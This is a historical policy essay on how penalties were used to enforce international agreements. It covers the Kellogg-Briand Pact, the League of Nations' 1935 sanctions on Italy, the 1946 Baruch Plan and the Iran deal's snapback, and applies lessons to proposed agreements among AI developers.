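While the Geneva committees were still writing the Protocol, Robert Lansing and William Borah disagreed over whether a rule against war needed any force behind it. Lansing had been US secretary of state during the First World War, and Borah was a leading US senator who had opposed American membership of the League. *The Outlawry of War* (Lansing and Borah, 1924) sets out their positions.

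Lansing argued that a law is effective only if conscience or force supports it. In his view, no authority above the nations could apply force, and not every nation had a conscience, so an attacked country had to defend itself. He also asked who would judge which side was the aggressor, since every government claims to fight in self-defence. The Protocol offered one answer within weeks. Lansing's remedy was to remove the causes of war through fair trade, frank diplomacy and mutual confidence, rather than to impose collective sanctions.

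Borah replied that societies had outlawed piracy and murder without waiting to abolish their causes. Governments had relied on force for three thousand years, and ten million men had just died in battle. He wanted a law against war backed by informed public opinion, which he thought no government could defy for long. The comparison with piracy and murder is weaker than it looks, because courts and navies also punished those crimes.

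Borah accepted some penalties. He wanted each country to prosecute its own citizens who fomented war, so that punishment would fall on a few leaders instead of a whole population. This would avoid blockading people who had no say in the decision, but a government that had started a war would also control the prosecutors. Borah also relied on public opinion, but people can condemn an aggressor only if they know who it is, so Lansing's question about who would judge applies to them as well. A procedure like the Protocol's for identifying an aggressor could therefore help opponents of sanctions as much as supporters.

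In August 1928 Briand, by then France's foreign minister, and Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, brought 15 states together to sign the Kellogg–Briand Pact, or Pact of Paris, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy. The pact contained no sanctions. Its preamble stated only that a signatory that went to war should lose the benefits of the treaty, so the others would no longer be bound to renounce war against it. More than 60 states eventually joined, including the United States and the Soviet Union, the two largest powers then outside the League.

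The Kellogg-Briand Pact, which carried no penalties, attracted far more participation than the Protocol, but it also required much less. It included no compulsory arbitration or inspections, and governments signed on the understanding that each could still fight in self-defence, as it defined the term. Japan signed and then invaded Manchuria in 1931. Japan was also a member of the League, which did not apply the sanctions in Article 16 of its Covenant. The invasion therefore counts as evidence against both pledges without penalties and penalties that nobody applies.

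### Buell and Dewey on whether peace needs sanctions

Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 revived the American argument over sanctions. In 1932 the Foreign Policy Association, a research organisation in New York, published a pamphlet in which its research director, Raymond Leslie Buell, argued that sanctions were necessary to international organisation and the philosopher John Dewey argued that they were not.

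Dewey had supported the outlawry movement since 1918, when the Chicago lawyer Salmon Levinson began it. In *An Innocent Abroad*, Westbrook (1993) disputes the common view that Dewey was naive about power. According to Westbrook, Dewey still believed that ideals need power behind them, but no longer believed that war could serve democratic ideals effectively. Dewey wanted to weaken the political elites who controlled foreign policy and leave real power with citizens.

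Dewey also wanted an international court that could hear a case brought by one side without the other's consent. This resembles the first half of the Protocol, in which either party could demand arbitration. Both camps could therefore accept a compulsory hearing, but they disagreed about what should happen to a state that refused one or ignored the result.

Other supporters of sanctions proposed adding them to the Pact of Paris. The Spectator (1933) reviewed one committee's plan for economic sanctions and thought that they would probably work in most cases and that they avoided many of the objections to military force. But the reviewer noted that the plan would require changes to the rights of neutral countries and might duplicate the League Council's work. The United States and, to a lesser degree, the Soviet Union produced so much of what they needed that a boycott would hardly affect them.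 So the plan might have solved Chamberlain's problem of outsiders by bringing the United States in, but it offered little protection against the United States.

British opponents of sanctions worried instead about the motives of the governments that would impose them. In a book reviewed by The Spectator (1937), the peace campaigner Helena Swanwick argued that the governments running the League were much like those that had fought in 1914, and would use sanctions to disguise national ambitions as a crusade. The Protocol offered some protection against this, because it kept the aggressor's territory intact and let the Council decide when sanctions should end. It gave less protection against selective enforcement, in which governments punish their enemies and excuse their friends.

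By 1932, the League had threatened sanctions under Article 16 but had never imposed them, so neither side could cite a case in which they had been used. The League first imposed them in 1935, against Italy.

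## The League of Nations' sanctions on Italy, 1935 to 1936

When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, China appealed to the League, which sent a commission and eventually condemned Japan but applied no sanctions. The historian Nicholas Mulder says in ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII* that the United States under President Herbert Hoover considered economic sanctions but did not impose them either. A great power planning a war could now expect criticism without punishment. Still, E-International Relations' *The Manchurian and Abyssinian Crises and the Failure of Collective Security* notes that Ethiopia, like China, thought first of appealing to the League, and in Britain an unofficial national poll, the Peace Ballot, showed strong support for the League in June 1935.

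### A quick verdict and a slow penalty

Italy prepared its breach openly, so nobody had to detect it. After a border clash in December 1934, Italy's dictator, Benito Mussolini, massed troops in the Italian colonies next to Ethiopia. Mulder's article *The economic weapon* (2022) puts the force at nearly 390,000 soldiers and 100,000 support staff, supplied by ships through the Suez Canal.

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Within days, the other fourteen members of the League's Council found that it had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. The Council's president refused the Italian delegate's request for a delay, according to *The Italian-Ethiopian Dispute and the League of Nations* (1937). The Assembly agreed with the Council's finding by fifty votes to one, with Albania, Austria and Hungary abstaining (TWL Ethiopia, *League of Nations Sanctions*). Almost all the governments therefore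 agreed on who the aggressor was in about a week, without the Geneva Protocol. Its drafters had feared that governments would avoid their duties by disagreeing on that question.

Fifty-two of the League's 58 members then applied sanctions, by the count in Farrell (2022), *The Modern History of Economic Sanctions*. The sanctions began on 18 November, more than six weeks after the invasion. Members stopped selling arms and certain war materials to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. The export ban left out oil, coal, pig iron and steel. Italy could also make its own weapons, as TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* points out, so the arms ban did little.

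The ban on Italian goods mattered most. If Italy could not export, it would have to pay for imports from its gold and foreign currency, which would eventually run out. One British official said the aim was to make Mussolini pay "through the nose", not to cripple him. Newspaper reports of British and League statistics show how much trade fell:

| Trade with Italy | A year earlier | Under sanctions |
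|---|---|---|
| British coal exports, December | 420,373 tons | 19,098 tons |
| British imports, January | about 1.9 million gold dollars | 70,400 gold dollars |
| Imports of 39 reporting countries, January | 17.6 million gold dollars | under 10 million gold dollars |

The coal figures come from the Evening Post's *Effect of Sanctions* (1936) and the others from *Sanctions Policy*, a newspaper report of May 1936. Members' exports to Italy fell by 44 per cent on average, according to a League report summarised in *Effects of Sanctions*. The League did not cause all of this decline. Private lenders had begun refusing Italy credit in the spring and summer of 1935, as Nicholas Mulder notes in Schaefer, Coates and colleagues (2022), *The Economic Weapon*, a forum on his book of the same name.

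*Efficacy of Trade Ban* (New Zealand Herald, 1935) reported an estimate that Italy's gold and foreign credits could last 15 months. *Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) puts the time needed to drain the reserves at roughly a year. But Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, five and a half months after the sanctions began.

### A settlement that would have rewarded the invader

Britain and France kept looking for a settlement while they punished Italy. *Sanctions and Security* (Baer, 1973) explains that League members wanted sanctions both to uphold the Covenant and to make Italy willing to negotiate. In early December 1935 the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, agreed on a plan that would have given Italy much of Ethiopia. French newspapers published the plan, the British public was furious, and the British cabinet abandoned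 it, after which Hoare resigned.

Hoare told the Commons on 19 December that he had been "terrified" of leading Ethiopia to think the League could do more than it could. This was partly an excuse, but a victim that expects others to punish its attacker may indeed refuse a poor settlement and then lose everything.

On 2 March 1936 Hoare's successor, Anthony Eden, proposed adding oil to the embargo, but ministers in London and Paris blocked the idea. Five days later German troops entered the Rhineland, and France had a new reason to want Italy's friendship. Emperor Haile Selassie left Addis Ababa on 2 May, and the Italians took the city on 5 May. On 4 July the League voted to end the sanctions, although Italy still held the country it had invaded. South Africa's delegate, Charles te Water, objected, asking whether the fifty nations had made successful Ethiopian resistance a condition of keeping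 their own promises.

### Why the punishers held back

Britain acted for domestic political reasons. Strang argues that by-election results had convinced the cabinet that it would lose badly in the autumn general election if it did not support sanctions. But British leaders wanted above all to avoid a war with Italy, and in September 1935, before the invasion, Britain and France had agreed on a moderate package of sanctions.

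League members could have closed the Suez Canal, through which Italy supplied its army. The British Admiralty thought this would force Italy to submit, according to a history quoted in Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*. Ministers ruled it out because Italy might have fought back. Even an oil embargo worried them. The Italian government denied having called an embargo an act of hostility, but said it would regard one as a distinctly unfriendly gesture.

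France and Britain also wanted Italy as an ally against Germany. According to Ristuccia, strong sanctions might have preserved the League but pushed Italy towards Hitler, while no sanctions might have kept Italy as an ally but ruined the League. France and Britain tried to keep both Italy and the League, but lost both. Some officials also feared that communists might take power if Mussolini fell. The American representative in Geneva, Hugh Wilson, recalled hearing repeatedly that sanctions must not drive Italy "to desperation" (TWL Ethiopia). The countries imposing sanctions thus deliberately kept them below the level that might have forced Mussolini to stop.

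Governments also considered their own trade losses, though these perhaps mattered less. They favoured raising economic pressure in stages, partly to avoid unnecessary losses. This looked reasonable because they expected a long war. Farrell explains that British and French officials thought the summer rains would slow the Italian army and give the sanctions time to work. Poison gas helped Italy win before the rains came.

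### Would an oil embargo have stopped the war?

On one reading, the sanctions failed because they were partial and late, and oil was the most important omission. According to the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. The League's own estimates make this claim hard to believe. Its experts thought that Italy held 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes of oil and oil products in December 1935, and that the army in Africa used 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. If the army had first claim on these stocks, they would have met its needs for about two to three years.

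An oil embargo would have hurt Italian industry before it hurt the army. League experts judged that even a universal embargo would take three to three and a half months to become fully effective. An embargo that began with the other sanctions in November would have reached full effect around the end of February, but if governments had accepted Eden's proposal in March, it would have reached full effect in June, after Addis Ababa had fallen.

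The other difficulty was the United States, which was outside the League and produced about two-thirds of the world's oil. In October 1935 newspapers reported that countries favouring sanctions supplied 85 per cent of Italy's mineral oil. But under an embargo American companies could replace those suppliers, and Italy had enough tankers to collect the oil itself, as a League sub-committee reported in *The Oil Sanctions*. President Franklin Roosevelt's government discouraged the trade but had no legal power to stop it. The Spectator (1935) described one cabinet member appealing to exporters to limit their sales. American oil shipments to Italy still rose fivefold, according to Strang. The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?* reports that the Senate refused to let Roosevelt impose an embargo.

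Ristuccia estimated what a League embargo on crude oil would have done if the United States had held its exports to "peacetime levels". Italy could have kept its factories running by making oil more expensive relative to labour if that phrase meant the highest monthly shipment before the war, about 11,400 tonnes, but industrial production would have fallen by 80 per cent if it meant the average, about 2,000 tonnes. The working paper concluded that the League would have failed on its own. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), also considered fuel oil and the residual oils that refineries used, and found that a League embargo could have succeeded if the United States had held its exports of each product to peacetime levels.

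According to both versions, an embargo on coal would not have changed the outcome. Germany, which had announced in 1933 that it was leaving the League, sold Italy about 4.7 million tonnes between November and June. Italy could have covered the remaining shortage from its stocks and by cutting heating and construction.

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the first reading. The sanctions were too slow to stop this war, and a wider embargo would have done more damage to Italy. Estimates of oil consumption cannot show whether that damage would have made Mussolini withdraw, so any answer is a guess about his decisions. Nicholas Mulder puts more weight on the League's failure to finance Ethiopia's defence, for which the economist John Maynard Keynes had recommended large-scale support at the time. Such aid would not have depended on American oil companies, but it would have had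 to reach Ethiopia before the Italian army did.

### Preparing for the penalty

Italy used the time before the sanctions to reduce their effect. The government began stockpiling coal on a large scale at the start of 1934, and by November 1935 the state railways held about 2.9 million tonnes, enough for roughly two months. The government took control of coal imports in July 1935, halted new construction in August and took control of oil imports in October. It also restricted the movement of money abroad. In December it asked Italian women to give their jewellery to the state to be melted down for gold. Some of these measures would have been useful in any war, so not all of them show that Italy feared the League.

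Any penalty announced in advance gives its target an incentive to prepare for it. A country that expects to lose access to oil can stockpile it, and an AI developer that expected its suppliers to cut it off after a breach could stockpile chips. Gradual sanctions give the target still more time. A deposit paid on joining, like those in Cherry and McEvoy's experiments, is harder to prepare for because somebody else already holds the money.

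Ristuccia reports that Italy also stopped publishing official statistics in retaliation for the sanctions, which made it harder for others to judge how well the sanctions were working. This is direct evidence that a penalty can reduce disclosure, although by then Italy was at war with one League member and under sanctions from most of the others.

### Did the sanctions help to cause a larger war?

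Nicholas Mulder's *The Economic Weapon* makes the more serious charge that fear of sanctions made Italy, Germany and Japan more aggressive. The Allied blockade of the First World War had killed hundreds of thousands of civilians, and these governments wanted supplies that no enemy could cut off. They lacked enough oil, metals and food at home, so they sought them through conquest. In a passage quoted by Tooze, the book concludes that economic pressure "meant to restrain aggressive expansion, now began to accelerate it".

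The best evidence concerns Germany. Its Reich Defence Council met in early December 1935, less than three weeks after the sanctions on Italy began. According to Mulder's account in ChinaTalk, officials at this and later meetings discussed Italy's experience and the need for an economy that could survive a blockade. In 1936 Hitler launched the Four Year Plan to prepare Germany for war and reduce its dependence on imports. This evidence shows that German planners studied the sanctions, but it does not show that they would have planned differently without them.

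Several facts suggest that the effect was not large. Mulder himself says that Germany's worries about blockade predated the Italian sanctions, and that some war with Nazi Germany was probably inevitable. Liane Hewitt, a contributor to the forum on the book, points out that the historian Henry Cord Meyer traced German plans for a self-sufficient Central Europe to the First World War. Even without Article 16, Germany would have had reason to fear the British navy in any future war.

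The argument is even weaker for Japan, which the League never punished. The National Interest's *In War, the Economic Weapon Is No Silver Bullet* emphasises domestic causes, including the influence of army officers and the 1936 assassination of the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, after which his ministry could no longer resist military spending. Japan and Germany both announced in 1933 that they were leaving the League, so the sanctions on Italy cannot explain their departure. Italy left in 1937, after the sanctions had ended.

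Other historians have nevertheless found the general argument persuasive. Harrison (2023), in a review titled *The Economic Weapon*, accepts that fear of sanctions shaped the aggressors' strategies and the timing of their attacks, but thinks the book does not adequately separate the effects of the wartime blockade from those of combat and mobilisation. Mulder is also more cautious than some summaries of his argument. In a passage quoted in another review, also titled *The Economic Weapon*, he attributes the move to autarky only "in part" to "blockade-phobia". The sanctions probably strengthened plans that Germany already had, and helped to end Italy's cooperation with Britain and France. Any estimate of how much they contributed to the Second World War remains an inference.

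### The weakest term in the deterrence condition

Italy's invasion of Ethiopia was certain to be detected, and League members agreed almost at once that Italy was the aggressor. They also imposed sanctions, so the chance of some punishment was high, but Mussolini had little reason to fear that it would be severe.

The 52 governments could keep their promise to punish Italy and still fail to deter it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose conquering Ethiopia was worth 100 to Mussolini, and he would lose 20 from mild sanctions and 200 from severe ones, including an effective oil embargo or the closure of the Suez Canal. If he expected mild sanctions with a 90 per cent chance and severe ones with a 10 per cent chance, his expected loss was 38. He would have been deterred only if he had put the chance of severe sanctions above about 44 per cent.

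The size of a penalty therefore affects the chance that others will impose it. In the forum, Benjamin Coates summarises Mulder's view that League sanctions failed because they were too strong, and so too difficult to use, rather than too weak. Coates warns that this comes close to the familiar claim that sanctions would work if governments tried them fully. The two claims have different implications, however. If the penalty was too small, the remedy is a larger one, but a larger penalty against Italy would have increased the risk of war for Britain and France and made them even less willing to impose it. The League's threats had worked against Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925, when the countries making them had much less to fear from their targets.

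## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and the demand for punishment without a veto

The League's Council could condemn Italy without Italy's vote. But the United Nations, founded in 1945, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each veto a Security Council decision to punish a state, even when that state was their own. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed an exception, so that a country that broke a treaty on atomic energy could not block its own punishment. The Soviet Union refused, and no treaty followed.

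### A plan that relied on early warning

Only the United States had atomic bombs in 1945, but its officials accepted that other countries would eventually build them and knew of no adequate defence. A simple ban would have been hard to check because the same mines, refineries and plants could supply both power stations and bombs. In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls.

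The State Department appointed a board of consultants to prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the board, and its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee that supervised the board, so the board's plan became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

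Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded that inspection alone could not enforce a ban. A single uranium enrichment plant of one type would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors could not look for a factory whose operating principle they did not know, and a government that meant to cheat would hide its discoveries. Constant checking would also challenge each nation's good faith, and a nation that suspected its neighbour would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

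They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the uranium and thorium mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material. Governments and companies could still run research reactors, and later power stations, using "denatured" material that couldn't be used in bombs without processing in another large plant. A uranium mine run by anyone else would be a breach, so nobody would have to prove that its owner had a military purpose.

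The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. Any United Nations guard would be little more than a token, so a government could seize the plants on its territory, but other governments could then seize theirs. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), the consultants thought a violator would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. Their plan thus contained a kind of trigger strategy. If one state left the agreement, the others would be released from it too, and all would start the race to build bombs from a similar position.

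Barnard and colleagues named no penalty beyond this and no body to impose one. They wrote only that other nations would have time for "counter-actions", alone or together. Wu reports that the consultants expected a violation to lead to war but considered how to organise that war a political question outside their remit. James Conant, a member of Acheson's committee, had told them to leave sanctions to the Security Council. According to a history published by OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, the drafters instead left penalties out because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

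### Five offences and no fixed punishment

President Truman appointed Baruch to present American policy to the Commission. Baruch kept much of the consultants' plan but thought that a warning was too little protection. In his speech of 14 June, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked the nations to agree on penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
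- possessing or separating material suitable for one;
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or held its licence;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or contrary to its terms.

Baruch did not specify the penalties. He said they could be as serious as the nations wished, but should be as immediate and certain as possible. A later American memorandum proposed that the Security Council should decide how to respond, without a veto. The Security Council would therefore have had to vote after a breach, whereas the Geneva Protocol had required the League of Nations Council to call for sanctions once it had identified the aggressor.

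Baruch argued first that there would be little time for debate, because he estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He also thought that a country would not give up a "winning weapon" for words alone, and that earlier attempts to simply renounce weapons had failed.

Baruch's other argument was that it would be a "deception" not to tell the public that security depended on punishment and punishment depended on the veto. This is a strong objection to a treaty that promises to punish everyone but lets five countries exempt themselves. It is weaker against the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which openly promised only a warning. In Wu's account, Baruch answered that Americans ought to know how little the warning amounted to.

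The United States had also wanted the veto when governments negotiated the United Nations Charter. American officials would not let an international body send American troops into a future war without US consent. Baruch's exception would have removed both the American and Soviet vetoes, but the United States risked less because it could expect most of the Council to support it.

### Would the clause have protected anyone?

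Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the penalties, which they thought were unworkable in the political conditions of the time. They admitted that their own plan was only a warning device, but argued that absolute security was unattainable. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the promise of swift and sure punishment added nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly prevent the Soviets from accepting one.

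Others shared some of these doubts. When Baruch consulted military leaders, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz questioned whether sanctions would be effective or acceptable, though General Spaatz supported them. Time reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Two weeks after the speech, *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* (1946) advised Acheson that the Commission should work out what an atomic authority would do before raising enforcement.

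There is a strong case that the clause added little protection. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. The United States could still fight a war even if the Soviet Union stopped the Council from authorising it. In their memorandum on sanctions, the Americans pointed to another legal route. They noted that the Charter already allowed self-defence against an armed attack, and suggested that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include some preparations for one.

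Removing the veto would have helped only if the Council's approval would have persuaded enough reluctant governments to fight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret bomb is worth 100 to a government and that a war over it would do that government 1,000 worth of harm, so any chance of war above 10 per cent would deter it. If the other powers would fight half the time without the Council's permission, they would deter it even with the veto in place. If they would fight only one time in twenty even with permission, removing the veto would not be enough to deter it.

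In a conversation in April 1946, Oppenheimer trusted Americans to act quickly if a foreign nation broke the rules. Baruch's deputy, John Hancock, was unsure that they would. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Hancock recalled that everyone had known about German and Japanese rearmament before the war, yet other countries had not prepared. He thought it would strain America's "moral fibre" to attack a country with atomic bombs over a violation. His doubt could support Baruch's wish for a firm commitment in advance, but it also suggests that governments might not honour one.

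### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal on 19 June. Governments would first agree to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each would then pass its own laws to punish violators, much as Borah had wanted countries to prosecute their own warmongers. A committee would study ways to ensure compliance, including international sanctions, but the veto would remain.

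This order suited the Soviet Union, which had no bombs to destroy. The United States would have disarmed before an inspection system was working, and a government that secretly built a bomb would have had to prosecute itself. Baruch's order favored the United States by letting it keep making bombs until a control system was operating and punishments were in place. In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts.

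On 30 December 1946, ten members of the Commission approved a report that included the ban on vetoes, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946). The margin helps explain why the Soviet government valued its veto. If the Security Council had divided along similar lines over an alleged violation, the Soviet Union would have had one ally and no way to block the verdict.

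The vote did not settle the matter, because the Security Council still had to act on the Commission's report. The Council sent the problem back to the Commission in March 1947, and the Commission announced a deadlock in May 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

### How much the penalty clause mattered

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda and information about the American bomb.

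One way to test this judgement is to consider the plan without Baruch's penalties. It would have been roughly the proposal in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which had several of the same drawbacks for Moscow.

The first was the American monopoly during the transition. Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would still be in a favourable position. Acheson's committee wrote in its covering letter that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs when the Authority began work. Baruch was under political pressure to keep this approach. According to a State Department record of an August meeting, he said two leading senators had been "most emphatic" about proceeding by stages.

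Access to Soviet territory was the other difficulty. Zaidi and Dafoe criticise Baruch for insisting on an early survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed secrets while the United States gave up little. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the Americans could have abandoned the process afterwards and lost little. But the consultants had also made surveying and controlling raw materials the Authority's first task. Oppenheimer told Baruch's team that his own plan, which had no penalties, was entirely incompatible with the Soviet system.

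The Soviet Union was also determined to have a bomb. It accelerated its programme after Hiroshima and continued it throughout the negotiations. The introduction to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, says that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

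Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official who wrote a history of the negotiations, gave the veto dispute more weight. In a passage quoted by Wu, he argued that it signaled to the Soviet government that the United States was attacking unity among the great powers, the basis of the postwar settlement, and that it let the Soviet Union refuse the plan "for the wrong reason". Soviet diplomats could defend the veto without explaining how much inspection they would accept.

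Bechhoefer's best example is a Soviet amendment of 1947 allowing the control body to decide inspection matters by majority vote "in appropriate cases". American negotiators could have asked which cases, moving the discussion to a less sensitive subject. Wu blames Baruch's inflexibility for the missed opportunity, but Baruch had resigned in early January. Any mistake in 1947 was his successors' decision to keep his position.

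These views can be reconciled. The penalty clause was probably not all that stood in the way of an agreement, because removing it would have left the monopoly, the access problem and the Soviet bomb programme. But the clause gave both governments something simpler to argue about, which made it harder to find out whether a more limited agreement was possible. The historian Shane Maddock, cited by Zaidi and Dafoe, goes further and calls Baruch's plan an obvious propaganda ploy. If he is right, the plan's failure is weak evidence of how governments respond to a penalty that its proposers sincerely want.

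### What carries over to AI developers

The vote of 1946 suggests that a party will resist a penalty if it expects its rivals to control the verdict. If the White House accord's six American signatories invited a Chinese AI developer to join and proposed to judge breaches by majority vote, the developer might react as Gromyko did. Removing every member's right to block a finding would look fair, but the Chinese company would expect to be outvoted. An arbitrator chosen by both sides might reduce that fear.

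The leading developer also has to decide what it will give up, and when. If it asks rivals to open their laboratories while it keeps its lead, they may refuse even if the penalty is reasonable. The parties would need to negotiate the order of disclosures alongside the penalty.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report also suggests a approach that does not depend on penalties, forbidding an activity that others can see rather than a purpose they would have to prove. Developers could agree, for instance, to train models above a certain size only in jointly supervised data centres, so that a large training run anywhere else would be a breach whatever the model was for. However, such a rule can fail if its technical assumptions are wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the consultants' denatured material, which was supposed to make national power stations safe, was not technically possible.

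AI would also be harder to control in this way. Private companies lead its development, knowledge about it is widespread, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect its supply chain to be harder to restrict without disrupting industry. They add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less strategically once a country can reliably retaliate, while AI has no obvious point where further progress stops being useful. A developer might therefore gain more from a hidden breach than a state that already had enough bombs would.

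For companies, however, enforcement should be easier than it was in 1946. A court can fine a developer without starting a war, and the developer can't veto the judgment. The Baruch Plan is more comparable to an agreement between the United States and China, since each can still veto a Security Council decision against itself. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 included a penalty designed to avoid a Security Council veto, but Iran had no veto to give up.

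## The Iran nuclear deal and its snapback of sanctions

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. If one of the governments complained that Iran was not keeping the deal, the old United Nations sanctions could return in 30 days, and no veto could block them. Diplomats called this the snapback. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, so inspectors' reports show how open Iran was before, during and after the penalty.

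### Limits and inspections in return for trade

Enriching uranium raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Many power stations need less than 5 per cent, while a bomb needs about 90. In the 2015 nuclear deal, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. It also agreed to run at most 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Natanz plant for ten years, and to stop enrichment at its underground Fordow site for 15.

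The US ambassador told the Security Council that Iran's stock of enriched uranium would shrink from enough for ten weapons to a fraction of the amount needed for one, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would check all this. Iran already had to admit its inspectors to declared sites. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more information and places. Inspectors could also monitor its uranium ore production for 25 years and its production of centrifuge parts for 20. On 16 January 2016, the agency confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps. The UN sanctions then ended, the European Union lifted most of its nuclear-related sanctions, and the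 United States stopped applying many of its own.

### How a vote to keep the relief could end it

The deal and Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed it, set out the route back to sanctions:

1. A party complains to a joint commission. The commission, foreign ministers and an advisory board have up to 35 days to settle the matter, unless the parties agree to extend the time.
2. If the complaint remains unsettled, any state in the deal may notify the Security Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance".
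3. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
4. If the Council does not adopt that resolution, six sanctions resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

The complaining state can stop the countdown to renewed sanctions by reporting that Iran has resolved the problem. Contracts that companies signed with Iran while sanctions were lifted stay valid if they were consistent with the deal.

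A Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The snapback kept this rule but reversed the question:

| | Ordinary sanctions vote | Snapback vote |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether to impose sanctions | Whether to keep them lifted |
| If the resolution fails | No sanctions | The sanctions return |
| Effect of any veto | Protects the accused state | Restores the sanctions |

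The United States, Britain or France could therefore complain about Iran and then veto continued sanctions relief. Germany could also complain but had no veto, so sanctions would have returned only if a permanent member vetoed the relief or fewer than nine Council members voted for it. Russia kept its veto but could not use it to stop sanctions from returning, whereas Baruch had asked the Soviet Union in 1946 to give up its veto over punishment.

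The snapback is an unusually pure example of a penalty agreed in advance. The parties had fixed its content, its timetable and who could start it, and nobody had to win a vote to impose it. But it was automatic only once a government had complained. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, points out that the complaining state only had to believe there had been a breach, and no court or inspector had to confirm it. She thought this requirement gave just enough protection against arbitrary use to make the snapback lawful.

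Galbraith also explains that the snapback clause mattered to the negotiators because the governments most worried about Iranian cheating could not be sure of finding the votes for new sanctions later. Without a way to restore the old ones, they would have risked giving up their main source of pressure for good. In this case a severe penalty made participation easier, because it reassured the governments that had to lift sanctions. Galbraith expected them to use the clause rarely, since acting alone would be politically damaging and the threat might be more useful than carrying it out.

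### A penalty that only Iran could suffer

The deal had no equivalent penalty for the other side. If the United States restored its sanctions, Iran could complain to the joint commission, but its only real remedy was to stop keeping its own promises. In theory Iran, as a party, could also have started the snapback, but that would have restored the sanctions on Iran.

The asymmetry began to matter on 8 May 2018, when President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and then restored American sanctions. Until the withdrawal, the agency had found Iran within the main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water, which is used in some reactors. A year after the withdrawal, on 8 May 2019, Iran began abandoning its commitments in steps, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of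 Iran* (2025).

The snapback threat did not change between 2018 and 2019, but Iran had less to lose from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sanctions relief was worth 100 to Iran, 80 of it from the United States and 20 from everyone else. Before the US withdrawal, a breach worth 50 to Iran would have put the whole 100 at risk. Afterwards, the 80 was gone whatever Iran did, so the snapback threatened only the remaining 20, and the same breach became worthwhile.

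Iran's only remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments, which the others could punish as a breach. Iran called its steps a response to the American withdrawal, while the Europeans treated them as non-performance. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it fined developers for skipping tests but set no penalty for a government that withdrew the computing power or legal protection it had promised in return. Deposits from both sides would reduce the problem, as long as neither side held the other's money.

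In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback. Its legal argument, circulated by the United Nations (2020), was that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that leaving the deal, a non-binding political arrangement, could not remove a right the resolution had given it. Nearly all the other Council members disagreed. A month later the United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but other governments carried on as before. No veto could stop the snapback, but it still depended on other states accepting that the country invoking it was entitled to do so.

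### The European trigger of August 2025

Britain, France and Germany began the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the complaint to the Security Council for more than five years. Using the snapback was likely to end what remained of the deal, much as a return to racing would end a joint slowdown in AI development. The deal recorded Iran's statement that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments.

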